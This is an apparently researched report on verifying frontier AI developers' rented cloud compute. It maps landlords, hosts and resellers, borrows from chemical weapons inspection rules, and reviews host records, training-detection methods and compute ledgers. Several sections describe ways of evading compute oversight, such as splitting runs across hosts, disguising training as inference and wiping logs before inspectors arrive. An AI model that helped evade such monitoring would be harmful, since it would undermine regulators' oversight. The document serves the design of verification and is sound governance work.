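# Verifying AI developers that rent cloud computing power

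## Who owns and runs the machines that train frontier models

Verification means using evidence beyond a party's own word to check whether it keeps a commitment. In a routine inspection, for example, inspectors visit a declared site, on a schedule or by random selection, and compare what they find with what the party declared, without needing to suspect wrongdoing first. In artificial intelligence, verification might involve checking whether a company trained a larger model than it reported, or whether it used chips declared for answering customers' questions to train a new model.

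AI rules are often based on computing power, or "compute". Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need tens of thousands of accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI, such as Nvidia's H100. That many chips fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a town, so they are harder to hide than a research idea. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes how cloud companies could help regulate AI, adds that few customers buy compute on this scale, so a rule with a high threshold would affect almost no one else. Without a check based on compute, governments depend on what developers report about themselves. When Heim and colleagues wrote, neither the EU's AI Act nor US Executive Order 14110 (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) had produced a practical scheme for spot checks.

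Legal thresholds for the size of a training run are set in FLOP, the arithmetic operations it uses. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies instead count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the institute divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says the conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and bandwidth, and is most accurate for training.

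Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.4 million chip-hours. Real runs take more chip-hours because they stay below the peak rate.

The two main kinds of workload, or computation, on these chips are training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) on data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to reported figures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's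 Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and it manages all its compute as one shared pool. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a contract for 100,000 chips whether they are used for training, and their use can change overnight without a change to the contract.

### From the land to the model

Up to six parties stand between the land under a data center and the person using a chatbot. The first is the landlord, or colocation provider, which supplies the building, power and cooling. *From Cloud to Compliance*, a guide by Kurzer, Chally and colleagues at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes the usual colocation lease, in which several tenants put their own servers in one building, share its electricity, cooling and physical security, and run their servers independently. Some landlords also sell server management and staffing, so the landlord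 and the server operator are not always separate. The sites can be very large. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, cites a twenty-year lease for roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus of the data-center company TeraWulf.

The chips may belong to a separate financing company. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic in a $63 billion deal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which cites Fortune. Such a company holds the title and the purchase records, but quite possibly has no employees who have handled the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database notes that outside investors or a data-center developer may jointly own some of the compute it lists under a technology company's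 name.

The host operates the chips and rents them out. Hosts include hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A host this large has many customers who are irrelevant to an inspector of frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier training.

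A developer may rent from a reseller, which sells capacity on machines that a separate host runs. Hyperscalers also resell capacity. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Those customers' workloads may therefore run in a building where Microsoft has no staff.

The developer, which designs and trains the model, comes next, followed by its customers. A cloud company can be both the developer's supplier and its reseller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to Anthropic and also sell access to its Claude models through their own cloud accounts, billing the customer and keeping a fee. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The cloud company, not the developer, holds the customer's account for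 those sales. The developer may not control the chips involved, and Epoch AI points out that it may be unable to move them to research.

Outsiders can identify only some of the companies in this chain. Epoch AI's database of 96 large AI data centers lists the chip owner, which may not own or operate the building, for 86 of them and a user for 71. It labels each entry on a scale from "confident" to "speculative". For about a quarter of the sites, it lists no user, even as a speculative guess.

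### What each form of rental lets the host see

Every host has billing information and some basic technical data on how its hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough for hosts to develop methods that distinguish frontier training from other work and measure how much compute it used. Hosts cannot learn from this information which data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. For that, a host would need the customer's code and data, or a mature form of "confidential computing", hardware protection that could let a customer prove such facts without revealing the underlying secrets. How much more than this minimum a host knows depends on what it rents out.

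The simplest case for an inspector is a campus built for one tenant. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. If that is right, the campus's electricity meter in effect measures one developer's power use. Epoch AI considers it likely, but less obvious, that Anthropic is the only user of another Amazon site, in Mississippi.

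In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a block of whole machines, which may be in the same hall as other customers' blocks. The customer installs its own operating system and all the software that runs on it. The host still has its list of machines, power readings, reports of broken parts and the traffic counters on its network switches, but it has no account on the machines and cannot list the programs running there. This kind of rental is important because it suits customers that want full control of their hardware and want to keep their methods private.

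When a customer rents virtual machines, the host's software runs beneath them and divides each physical server among customers, so the host has a record of who had which share at what minute. In principle the host could also read a customer's memory, though contracts and security design limit this. With managed services, the customer submits a training job or asks for a model to answer requests, and the host's software runs the work, so the host also has a log of every job, its size and its duration.

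Anthropic, at least, has moved toward doing its own scheduling. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that it spent years building a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which workload runs on which chips at which cloud. The developer therefore has the full plan of what ran where, while each host has only the part for its own machines. That part is still informative. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers, who compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute requirements.

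### Where the large developers get their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' machines, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) uses SpaceX's. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, with the range it considers 90% likely.

| Developer | Main sources of compute | Owner of most of the chips | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
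|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Cloud companies | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google; from 2026 also Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Cloud companies | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta; rentals from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, probably small in 2025 | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
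| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, some cloud rental | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, in gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI checked the estimate based on those figures against one based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The two nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, the spending-based estimate is 506,000, about a third higher than the power-based estimate of 384,000. Anthropic's total comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors its own estimate of Anthropic's capacity. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Late growth, cheaper chips or a mismatch in accounting might explain the difference. A verifier with access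 to the hosts' invoices and meters could settle the question, which an outsider can only model.

These arrangements also change quickly. As far as Epoch AI can tell, the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis was entirely xAI's own until May 2026. SpaceX has since rented all of it, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google was to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month, although Google itself hosts Anthropic and has agreed to host Meta. "Host" and "developer" therefore describe a company's role at one site on one date, and an inspector relying on a 2025 list would now look for the wrong developer's model at Colossus 1.

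Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic can largely cancel its SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice. But it must pay Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. A register of large tenants would therefore become outdated first at sites like Colossus, where tenants can leave on short notice.

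Anthropic is also trying to depend less on companies that compete with it. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment, for $125.2 billion over five years. That would remove the cloud company from the arrangement, and perhaps also its independent record of how the equipment is used. According to UA.News, the October 26 prospectus put Anthropic's future commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, and an updated version put them at $895.4 billion through 2045. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17, so the paperwork was still changing then.

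### Developer D and its suppliers

In a hypothetical case, developer D rents 100,000 H100 chips as bare metal, with 60,000 from hyperscaler A, 30,000 from neocloud B and 10,000 abroad through reseller E. Neocloud B owns and operates its machines, but they are in a building owned by landlord C. Reseller E operates no machines and buys its capacity from a local company that D has never dealt with.

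In a 30-day month, D can use 72 million chip-hours: 43.2 million with A, 21.6 million with B and 7.2 million through E. At peak rate, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, so E's chips alone could take D past the AI Act's threshold within a month, even at a quarter of that rate. Because they are abroad, these chips fall under another country's law as well as any US rules on remote access to chips.

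The staff at C's building can let an inspector in, show the electricity meter, and name B as their tenant, but they may never have heard of D. Neocloud B can identify the racks that D rents and show how much power they drew on a given day, but not what they computed. At the foreign site, the operator's customer file lists E's name. Only D has an overview of all 100,000 chips, and D may have spread a single training run over more than one of the sites.

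The table shows who would normally hold which records under the bare-metal assumption. Heim and colleagues' account of providers' data partly supports the host's column, and the other entries follow from who operates which equipment. Under a managed service, the host would also have job logs and possibly code. When a developer uses its own company's machines, as SpaceXAI does, most of the columns merge into one, so an inspector has fewer independent records to compare. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal supply too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by not counting itself as a customer.

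| Evidence | Landlord (C) | Chip owner, if separate | Host (A, B, E's supplier) | Reseller (E) | Developer (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Floor space and racks only | Purchase records, serial numbers | Serial numbers and exact location | Number of chips sold on | The chips its software detects |
| Contract | Lease with the host | Equipment lease | Rental contract with D or E | Contracts with both sides | All its own rental contracts |
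| Customer identity | The host | The company that leases the chips | D, or only E where E stands between | D | Its own direct customers |
| Power readings | Per building or hall | None | Per rack or machine | None | What the chips report to its software |
| Network logs | Cables and carriers entering the building | None | Traffic volumes between machines and to the outside | None | Traffic of its own workloads |
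| Code | None | None | None | None | Complete |
| Model weights | None | None | On its machines, without a login to read them | None | Complete |

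## How chemical weapons inspections treat owners, operators and customers

The chemical industry also separates ownership, operation and use. One company may own the land under a plant, another may run the reactors, and a third may own the product. International inspectors still visit private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty signed in 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires governments to accept inspections of factories that handle certain chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these inspections under procedures in the treaty's Verification Annex.

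### Which sites a government declares

The treaty binds governments rather than companies, so each member government has to collect information from companies under its own law and declare it to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) is a non-binding guide for the national offices that do this work. The first declaration is due within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for a country, and others follow every year. For the riskier industrial chemicals, the government reports each year's activity within 90 days of the end of the year, and the next year's planned activity at least 60 days before that year begins. It has to declare any activity a plant adds later at least five days before the work starts.

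The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have little or no peaceful use, and some of their ingredients. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, can have large commercial markets. The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk.

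The Verification Annex defines an industrial site at three levels. A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained building or area with one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants in the same place "under one operational control", along with common infrastructure such as utilities, warehouses and laboratories. A site's declaration includes its address and the name of the "owner, company, or enterprise operating it". This phrase leaves some doubt about whose name to declare, but the site's boundary depends on who operates it, not on who owns the chemicals inside.

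Declarations contain little information about customers. For a Schedule 2 chemical sold within the country, the declaration gives the type of destination (another industrial company, a trader or something else) and, if possible, the final type of product. For a direct export, it gives the country. It does not have to name the buyer in either case. A buyer of a Schedule 2 chemical is declared only if it becomes an operator itself, by processing or consuming more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne at its own plant, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a company that buys and uses a thousand tonnes of phosgene does not have to be declared for that reason.

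The rules are stricter for buyers in countries outside the treaty. Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a country that has not joined, the exporting government must obtain a certificate from the government there. In it, the importing government states the quantity, the intended use and the names and addresses of the end users, and promises that nobody will transfer the chemical again. Schedule 2 exports to non-members needed the same certificate for the treaty's first three years, after which the treaty prohibited trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

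### A routine inspection from selection to report

The limits on inspections depend on the class of site. The table gives the Annex's figures, and the US regulations in eCFR's *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections* have the same notice periods, durations and caps.

| Class of site | Size that makes it open to inspection | Notice | Longest inspection | Yearly cap | Facility agreement |
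|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility; research laboratories making under 100 grams a year are exempt | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 for the first inspection) | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Required |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Two per site | Required unless both sides agree to do without one |
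| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Two per site, and a national cap | Only if the government asks for one |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Two per site, and the same national cap | Only if the government asks for one |

The national cap covers the last two classes together. Each year, a country can receive three inspections plus one for every 20 sites it declares in those classes, up to 20 inspections. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight. A country with 1,000 can receive 20, so its average site has at most a 2% chance of an inspection in any year.

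The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. It gives every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold a first inspection, then decides how often to return based on risk. It also has to keep the exact timing unpredictable.

The OPCW then notifies the government, naming the site and the inspectors, and the government has one hour to acknowledge the notice. It must also help the team reach the site within 12 hours of arriving in the country. The notice period for a Schedule 1 facility ends when the team enters the country, so the facility can have 36 hours of warning in practice.

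At the site, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The US rules for this briefing are in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which escorts the inspectors at American plants. The briefing must cover the layout, the boundary of the declared facility, the process flow, and any listed chemicals on the site, whether or not the company declared them.

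Inspectors then choose what to examine. They can interview staff in the presence of government representatives, request photographs and ask for samples. They cannot operate the plant themselves, but they can ask the staff to run a process for them. At a Schedule 2 site they concentrate on the declared plants and may ask to see other areas to clear up an ambiguity. The Annex gives inspectors a general right to examine relevant records, but more specific rules override it. Schedule 2 sites must provide records, as appropriate, to show that nobody has diverted the chemicals. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, inspectors see records only if they and the government agree that this would help.

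The inspection team gives its preliminary findings in writing to the government and the site's staff within 24 hours of finishing. Its final report, due within ten days, is confidential and contains only facts relevant to compliance. The government can attach comments. If questions remain, the head of the OPCW asks the government for clarification. If the uncertainty persists or the facts suggest a breach, the head informs the Executive Council, a body of member states.

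Two legal arrangements make these visits acceptable to companies with secrets. The first is the facility agreement, which sets out in advance how inspectors will examine a particular site. For a Schedule 2 site, it covers the frequency, intensity and detailed procedures of inspections. Each agreement is between the government and the OPCW, not the company running the plant, and follows a model that the member states have approved.

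The second device is managed access, under which the government and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors see. The rules come from the part of the Annex on challenge inspections, which take place when one government suspects a breach in another country and asks the OPCW to inspect a place there. The inspected government must allow as much access as it can, given its constitutional rules on property and searches, and may take measures to protect national security. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation. Managed access also applies to routine visits to other organic chemical plants, and to the undeclared parts of a Schedule 2 site that has no facility agreement.

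### Contract production and shared chemical parks

In toll production, a customer typically supplies the raw materials and pays another company to process them. The customer may own all the material in the reactor. Guidance written specifically for toll production is hard to find, from either the OPCW or national authorities, so responsibility has to be determined from the definition of a plant site. Under that definition, the company running the reactor operates the plant, so the government declares that company's site and inspectors go there.

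The treaty has no test for operational control, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, suggests one. The operator is probably responsible for the budget, profit and cost control, production planning and decisions about the plants. The owner is not necessarily the operator. A toll customer may decide what the plant makes and when, but it does not usually control the plant's budget or workforce. The test is harder to apply when one customer books a whole plant for years and plans all its production.

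Several companies can also operate inside one fence, as in a chemical park. The Bureau tells companies that a plant site may cover only part of the fenced area. A business that is a tenant of the complex, or that supplies its neighbors under contract without taking direction from them, is not part of a neighbor's plant site, even if one parent company owns both businesses. However, a shared waste-treatment plant or laboratory can count as part of a tenant's site even if another company controls it, and inspectors can then see it on negotiated terms.

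Under the Bureau's method, a company draws the boundary by starting with the declared plant. It moves up its organization chart until it finds the level responsible for budget and production planning, lists every plant at that location under the same management, and adds the infrastructure that supports those plants. During an inspection, the company may have to prove where its control ends, using contracts, organization charts and signs on buildings. It should also be ready to give the inspectors a tour of the whole complex.

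The Bureau's example of drawing the boundary too tightly is a complex with four business groups that declares 20 plant sites, which would be hard to justify and could lead to 20 separate inspections. A plant across town is a separate site even if it has the same owner. Under the UK guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which covers the annual form for organic chemicals, each declaration also describes a single site.

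### Consent and warrants in the United States

A treaty between governments does not by itself give inspectors access to a private company's site. In the United States, the regulation in the eCFR requires the government to give written notice to both the owner and the "operator, occupant or agent in charge". The government aims to send this notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The Bureau separately asks the person named in the facility's declaration whether the facility consents. If it has no consent after four hours, it seeks an administrative warrant. For a Schedule 2 site with 48 hours' notice, that leaves the Bureau about 38 hours to obtain the warrant before the team is due.

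The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of a facility may consent to an inspection, and whoever consents represents that they have the authority to do so. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, consent covers any area of the facility, any item there, interviews with staff and all records that the inspectors need, except for technology under military export controls. The leader of the US escort team decides whether a particular request is reasonable. A facility agreement settles a site's inspection procedures but does not remove the right to refuse, so the Bureau may still need a warrant. Customers have no role in giving consent unless they also hold one of the positions listed above. At a data center, the equipment covered by consent would include other tenants' machines, which raises privacy and contract problems that a chemical plant seldom has.

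The rules apply to one absent party, a previous owner who sold the plant but kept its old records. The new owner must tell the Bureau when it receives notice of an inspection, and the previous owner then has to supply the records for the inspectors.

### Applying the rules to rented chips

Much of this system could work for data centers. Hosts have permanent buildings, staff and inventories of machines, so a government could require them to declare their sites, as chemical operators must. In the example from the previous section, neocloud B would declare its machines in landlord C's building, and C's power and cooling equipment would be common infrastructure. A facility agreement could specify which halls inspectors may enter, who accompanies them and how to shield other tenants' machines. Under managed access, if B refused to open some racks, it would have to offer other evidence, such as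 the racks' power readings.

Operational control is harder to assign. A managed service resembles toll production, because the host runs the customer's job. Bare-metal rental is more like leasing a reactor in a chemical park. Developer D decides what its 60,000 chips at hyperscaler A compute and when, which is like production planning, while A maintains the hardware and controls the site's budget, so the Bureau's criteria point to both companies. A law for AI would have to name the responsible party, or make each company responsible for its own part, rather than rely on the phrase "operational control".

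Computation also leaves different evidence from chemical production. Chemical inspectors can take samples to check that a plant has not made a Schedule 1 chemical, and send them to outside laboratories if necessary. A finished computation leaves only data, such as logs and saved weights, and a tenant with full control of its machines can delete its own copies. After D has wiped and returned the machines, inspecting the chips would not reveal whether they had trained a model or answered customers' questions. The better precedent is the Schedule 1 regime, which combines inspections with monitoring instruments installed at the site. If an instrument shows an anomaly, the OPCW must immediately find out whether an equipment fault or the facility's own activity caused it. Comparable instruments at a data center would have to record power use or network traffic while the work was running.

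Notice periods that suit chemical plants are too long for computing. At peak speed, D's 60,000 chips at A would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, in about 23 hours. At a third of that speed, they would need about three days. D could start such a run after receiving 120 hours' notice and finish it before the inspectors arrived. It could also save a run's progress at B, clear the machines there and continue at A.

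Shortening the notice would only partly help. In a challenge inspection, the inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, but then has up to 108 hours to provide access to a disputed site, for a total of 120. The Annex partly addresses this delay. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, even if the inspectors are not there yet. A data-center rule could go further by requiring the host to preserve network logs, power readings and customer records from the moment notice arrives. The host would have to hold these records itself, because D could otherwise delete them.

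Even with prompt access, the staff at the site may not be able to answer inspectors' main question. A chemical operator can describe its reactions at the opening briefing because it runs them, but B's engineers could not describe D's training run. The Annex's right to interview "facility personnel" would not obviously extend to D's researchers in another city. Under a rule modeled on the US rule for previous owners, B would tell the authorities that D holds the missing records, and D would have a legal duty to provide them.

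Reseller E poses a different problem, because the operator of the foreign site knows only E as its customer. The treaty's certificate for exports to non-members, which names the end user and prohibits further transfer, could serve as a model. A similar rule for rented chips would require E to give the operator D's name and would bar D from passing the capacity on without notice.

Even full disclosure at each site would not show how much compute D uses in total. Under Schedule 3, a government declares a site only if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year. A customer could order 25 tonnes from each of four manufacturers, and none of the four would cross the threshold on that order alone. Governments also report national totals for each listed chemical, but those totals do not identify buyers. If AI rules counted compute only site by site, D could split a large run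 among A, B and E and keep each part below the limit.

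## Checking the developer's records against the host's

To find that total, a verifier could start with the developer's records or its hosts' records. The developer knows everything it ran but may have a reason to leave something out. Each host knows only about its own machines but usually gains less from hiding a customer's work. The verifier can compare both sets of records and ask for an explanation of every difference, as accountants do when they reconcile a company's books with its bank statements.

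### What a host's records show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods of overseeing AI chips by how close they are to practical use. It counts hosts' billing, power and network records among the methods that would work today, because hosts already collect them for commercial purposes. The main weakness of these records is that each company's records cover only its own machines.

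The allocation log shows which machines a customer could use and when. The invoice shows what the customer owes, which may not match what the customer used. Under a contract with a fixed minimum payment, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, the invoice could be the same for a busy month and an idle one. Power readings show whether the machines were working, and traffic counters help show whether they were working together, as the chips in a large training run must.

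Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn these records into an audit that could help enforce US export controls. A host would gather its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer and calculate how much compute the customer used. It would then check the sum of the customer's jobs against the chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would send the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an approved auditor. The calculation is:

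compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reach. An H100's peak is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, about half its 8-bit rate. At 40% utilization, the 30,000 chips that developer D rents from neocloud B would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month.

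Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers for a host to find. Avellar and Grunewald would let a host that cannot measure utilization assume a standard value or estimate one from power use. For D's chips at B, assuming 30% gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming 50% gives 3.9 × 10²⁵. These estimates differ by more than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Methods for estimating a training run's FLOP without relying on the developer are also at an early stage. *FLOP around and find out* reports a test of such methods on a machine with only two Nvidia V100 chips, a much older model than the H100. Chip-hours are therefore a better basis for comparing records, since both the host and the tenant can count them directly.

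How long a host keeps this information probably depends on why it collected it. It is likely to keep invoices for years because it needs them for its accounts. Detailed power and traffic readings take up a lot of storage and lose most of their commercial value once the machines are running well, so a host may soon delete them or keep only averages. An inspector who asks in November about a June training run might find the invoice but not the detailed readings.

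Few existing rules would prevent this. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs. However, foreign data centers that the US government has approved in advance to receive chips must keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring hosts to keep their usage records for at least the six months between reports. Heim and colleagues suggest telecommunications as a precedent, since some governments require companies in that industry to keep information about customers' activities for a fixed period.

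### What encryption and bare-metal rental hide

Even complete records would not include the contents of a customer's work. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, discusses technical barriers to seeing those contents (encryption and confidential computing) and the hosts' own policies, which limit their access to customer data. Ordinary encryption protects data while a customer stores or sends it. Confidential computing also protects it during processing, so that even the host cannot read it.

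Ansari describes a version of confidential computing on the H100 that does not yet support workloads running on several chips at once. It would therefore do little to hide a frontier training run or to prove facts about one. Even if it supported such workloads, the host would still know how many chips the customer had and how much electricity they used.

In principle, bare-metal rental hides less of the data's content from the host, but it hides more of the chips' activity. The H100 has built-in counters that track its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with neighboring chips. A host that runs its own software on the machine can read them, but a bare-metal host needs the tenant's cooperation, and the tenant might alter the readings before passing them on. Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them to find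 faults, not to resist tampering.

### Detecting training from the outside

Computer scientists have tried to fill this gap by developing classifiers that detect AI training from power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips are. According to Ansari, such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. Their accuracy falls when a developer distributes training across several hosts, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who deliberately disguise their work.

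Physics limits how well a developer can disguise training as answering requests. Answering a request takes only a forward pass, in which the model processes data. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass and so uses more energy.

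That paper considers two kinds of cheat. One is a cloud tenant that controls its own programs but not the operating system or hardware. The other is a company that operates the hardware and wants to deceive a regulator, which in theory is harder to monitor. A bare-metal tenant such as D is between the two, because it controls the operating system but not the building, power supply or network switches. A detection method that works against an ordinary cloud tenant might therefore fail against D, especially if it depends on software running on D's machines.

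In June 2025, RAND, a US research organization, published a study of how well cloud companies could detect large training runs. Ansari describes it as game-theoretic, meaning that it models the host and the customer as opponents who respond to each other's strategies. The study's main signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these operations, so a high share suggests AI work.

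One of the study's examples is BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. Training it took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate from a model's size and the amount of training data. A developer could try to hide a run this large by presenting it as about 40 runs of 10²² FLOP each. RAND recommends combining technical detection with methods that do not depend on compute, such as know-your-customer checks. These checks cover a customer's identity and intentions, so splitting a run does not defeat them in the same way.

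This study does not settle whether a host could catch D. Inference also consists mostly of multiply-accumulate operations, so the signal separates AI from other computing better than it separates training from inference. A bare-metal host cannot count the instructions on its tenant's machines. The example is also small by current standards, since BLOOM used only about 4% of the AI Act's threshold. A developer hiding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in pieces of the same size would need 1,000 of them. Unless it trained the pieces separately, each would have to start from the weights saved by the previous one, and moving those weights between accounts or hosts could leave a trace.

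Such traces are part of the reason that Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Compute structuring means splitting or changing workloads to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist assume that hosts can track each job's operations, its memory use, the traffic between its chips and its internet traffic, and can share anonymized reports of large jobs. Under these assumptions, their method detects the evasion strategies they consider. As *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out, the weak point in this argument is that every host must be able to classify the jobs on its own chips. If a tenant can make training look like inference, the hosts will share incorrect reports.

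A simpler approach is to count chip-hours without classifying them. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring AI compute below legal thresholds, partly to catch customers who split up their usage to stay under them. Ansari describes a related proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for hosts to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold. The host would not need to see the customer's code or data. But most large customers would trigger these warnings through ordinary business, so someone would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

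The building's electricity supply offers evidence that does not depend on the honesty of the host or the tenant. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a simulation in which a power meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. Nobody has yet reported a similar test in a working data center with several tenants.

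### The developer's ledger

The developer knows what each job was for, so it can answer the question that the host's records leave open. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record this information in a standard database, or compute ledger. They want to verify whether a company has slowed its development of more capable AI by moving chips to other work, such as serving customers. The ledger could also help check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs.

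Each entry would list the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip and the period when it ran. The rest of the entry would depend on which of four types of workload the job is.

| Type of workload | Person or account recorded | Material recorded | Links to other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
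| External inference (serving customers) | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal inference (the company's own use of its models) | Access key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the material feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring, such as checks for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The workloads it monitors |

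Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The ledger would leave out transcripts from customers whose data the company has promised not to retain. It would link jobs to each other because AI agents can now start other jobs themselves. An auditor looking at a large experiment could then trace it back to the agent that launched it.

The company would then express the compute of its different chips in a common unit and divide it into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms, and preparing data. Dean and Larsen also include any research that improves capabilities while serving another purpose, such as safety. They propose that AI systems and human reviewers share the classification, and they acknowledge that many cases would be borderline. The company would also estimate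 its idle compute, including downtime, new racks not yet in use, and spare machines kept ready for failures.

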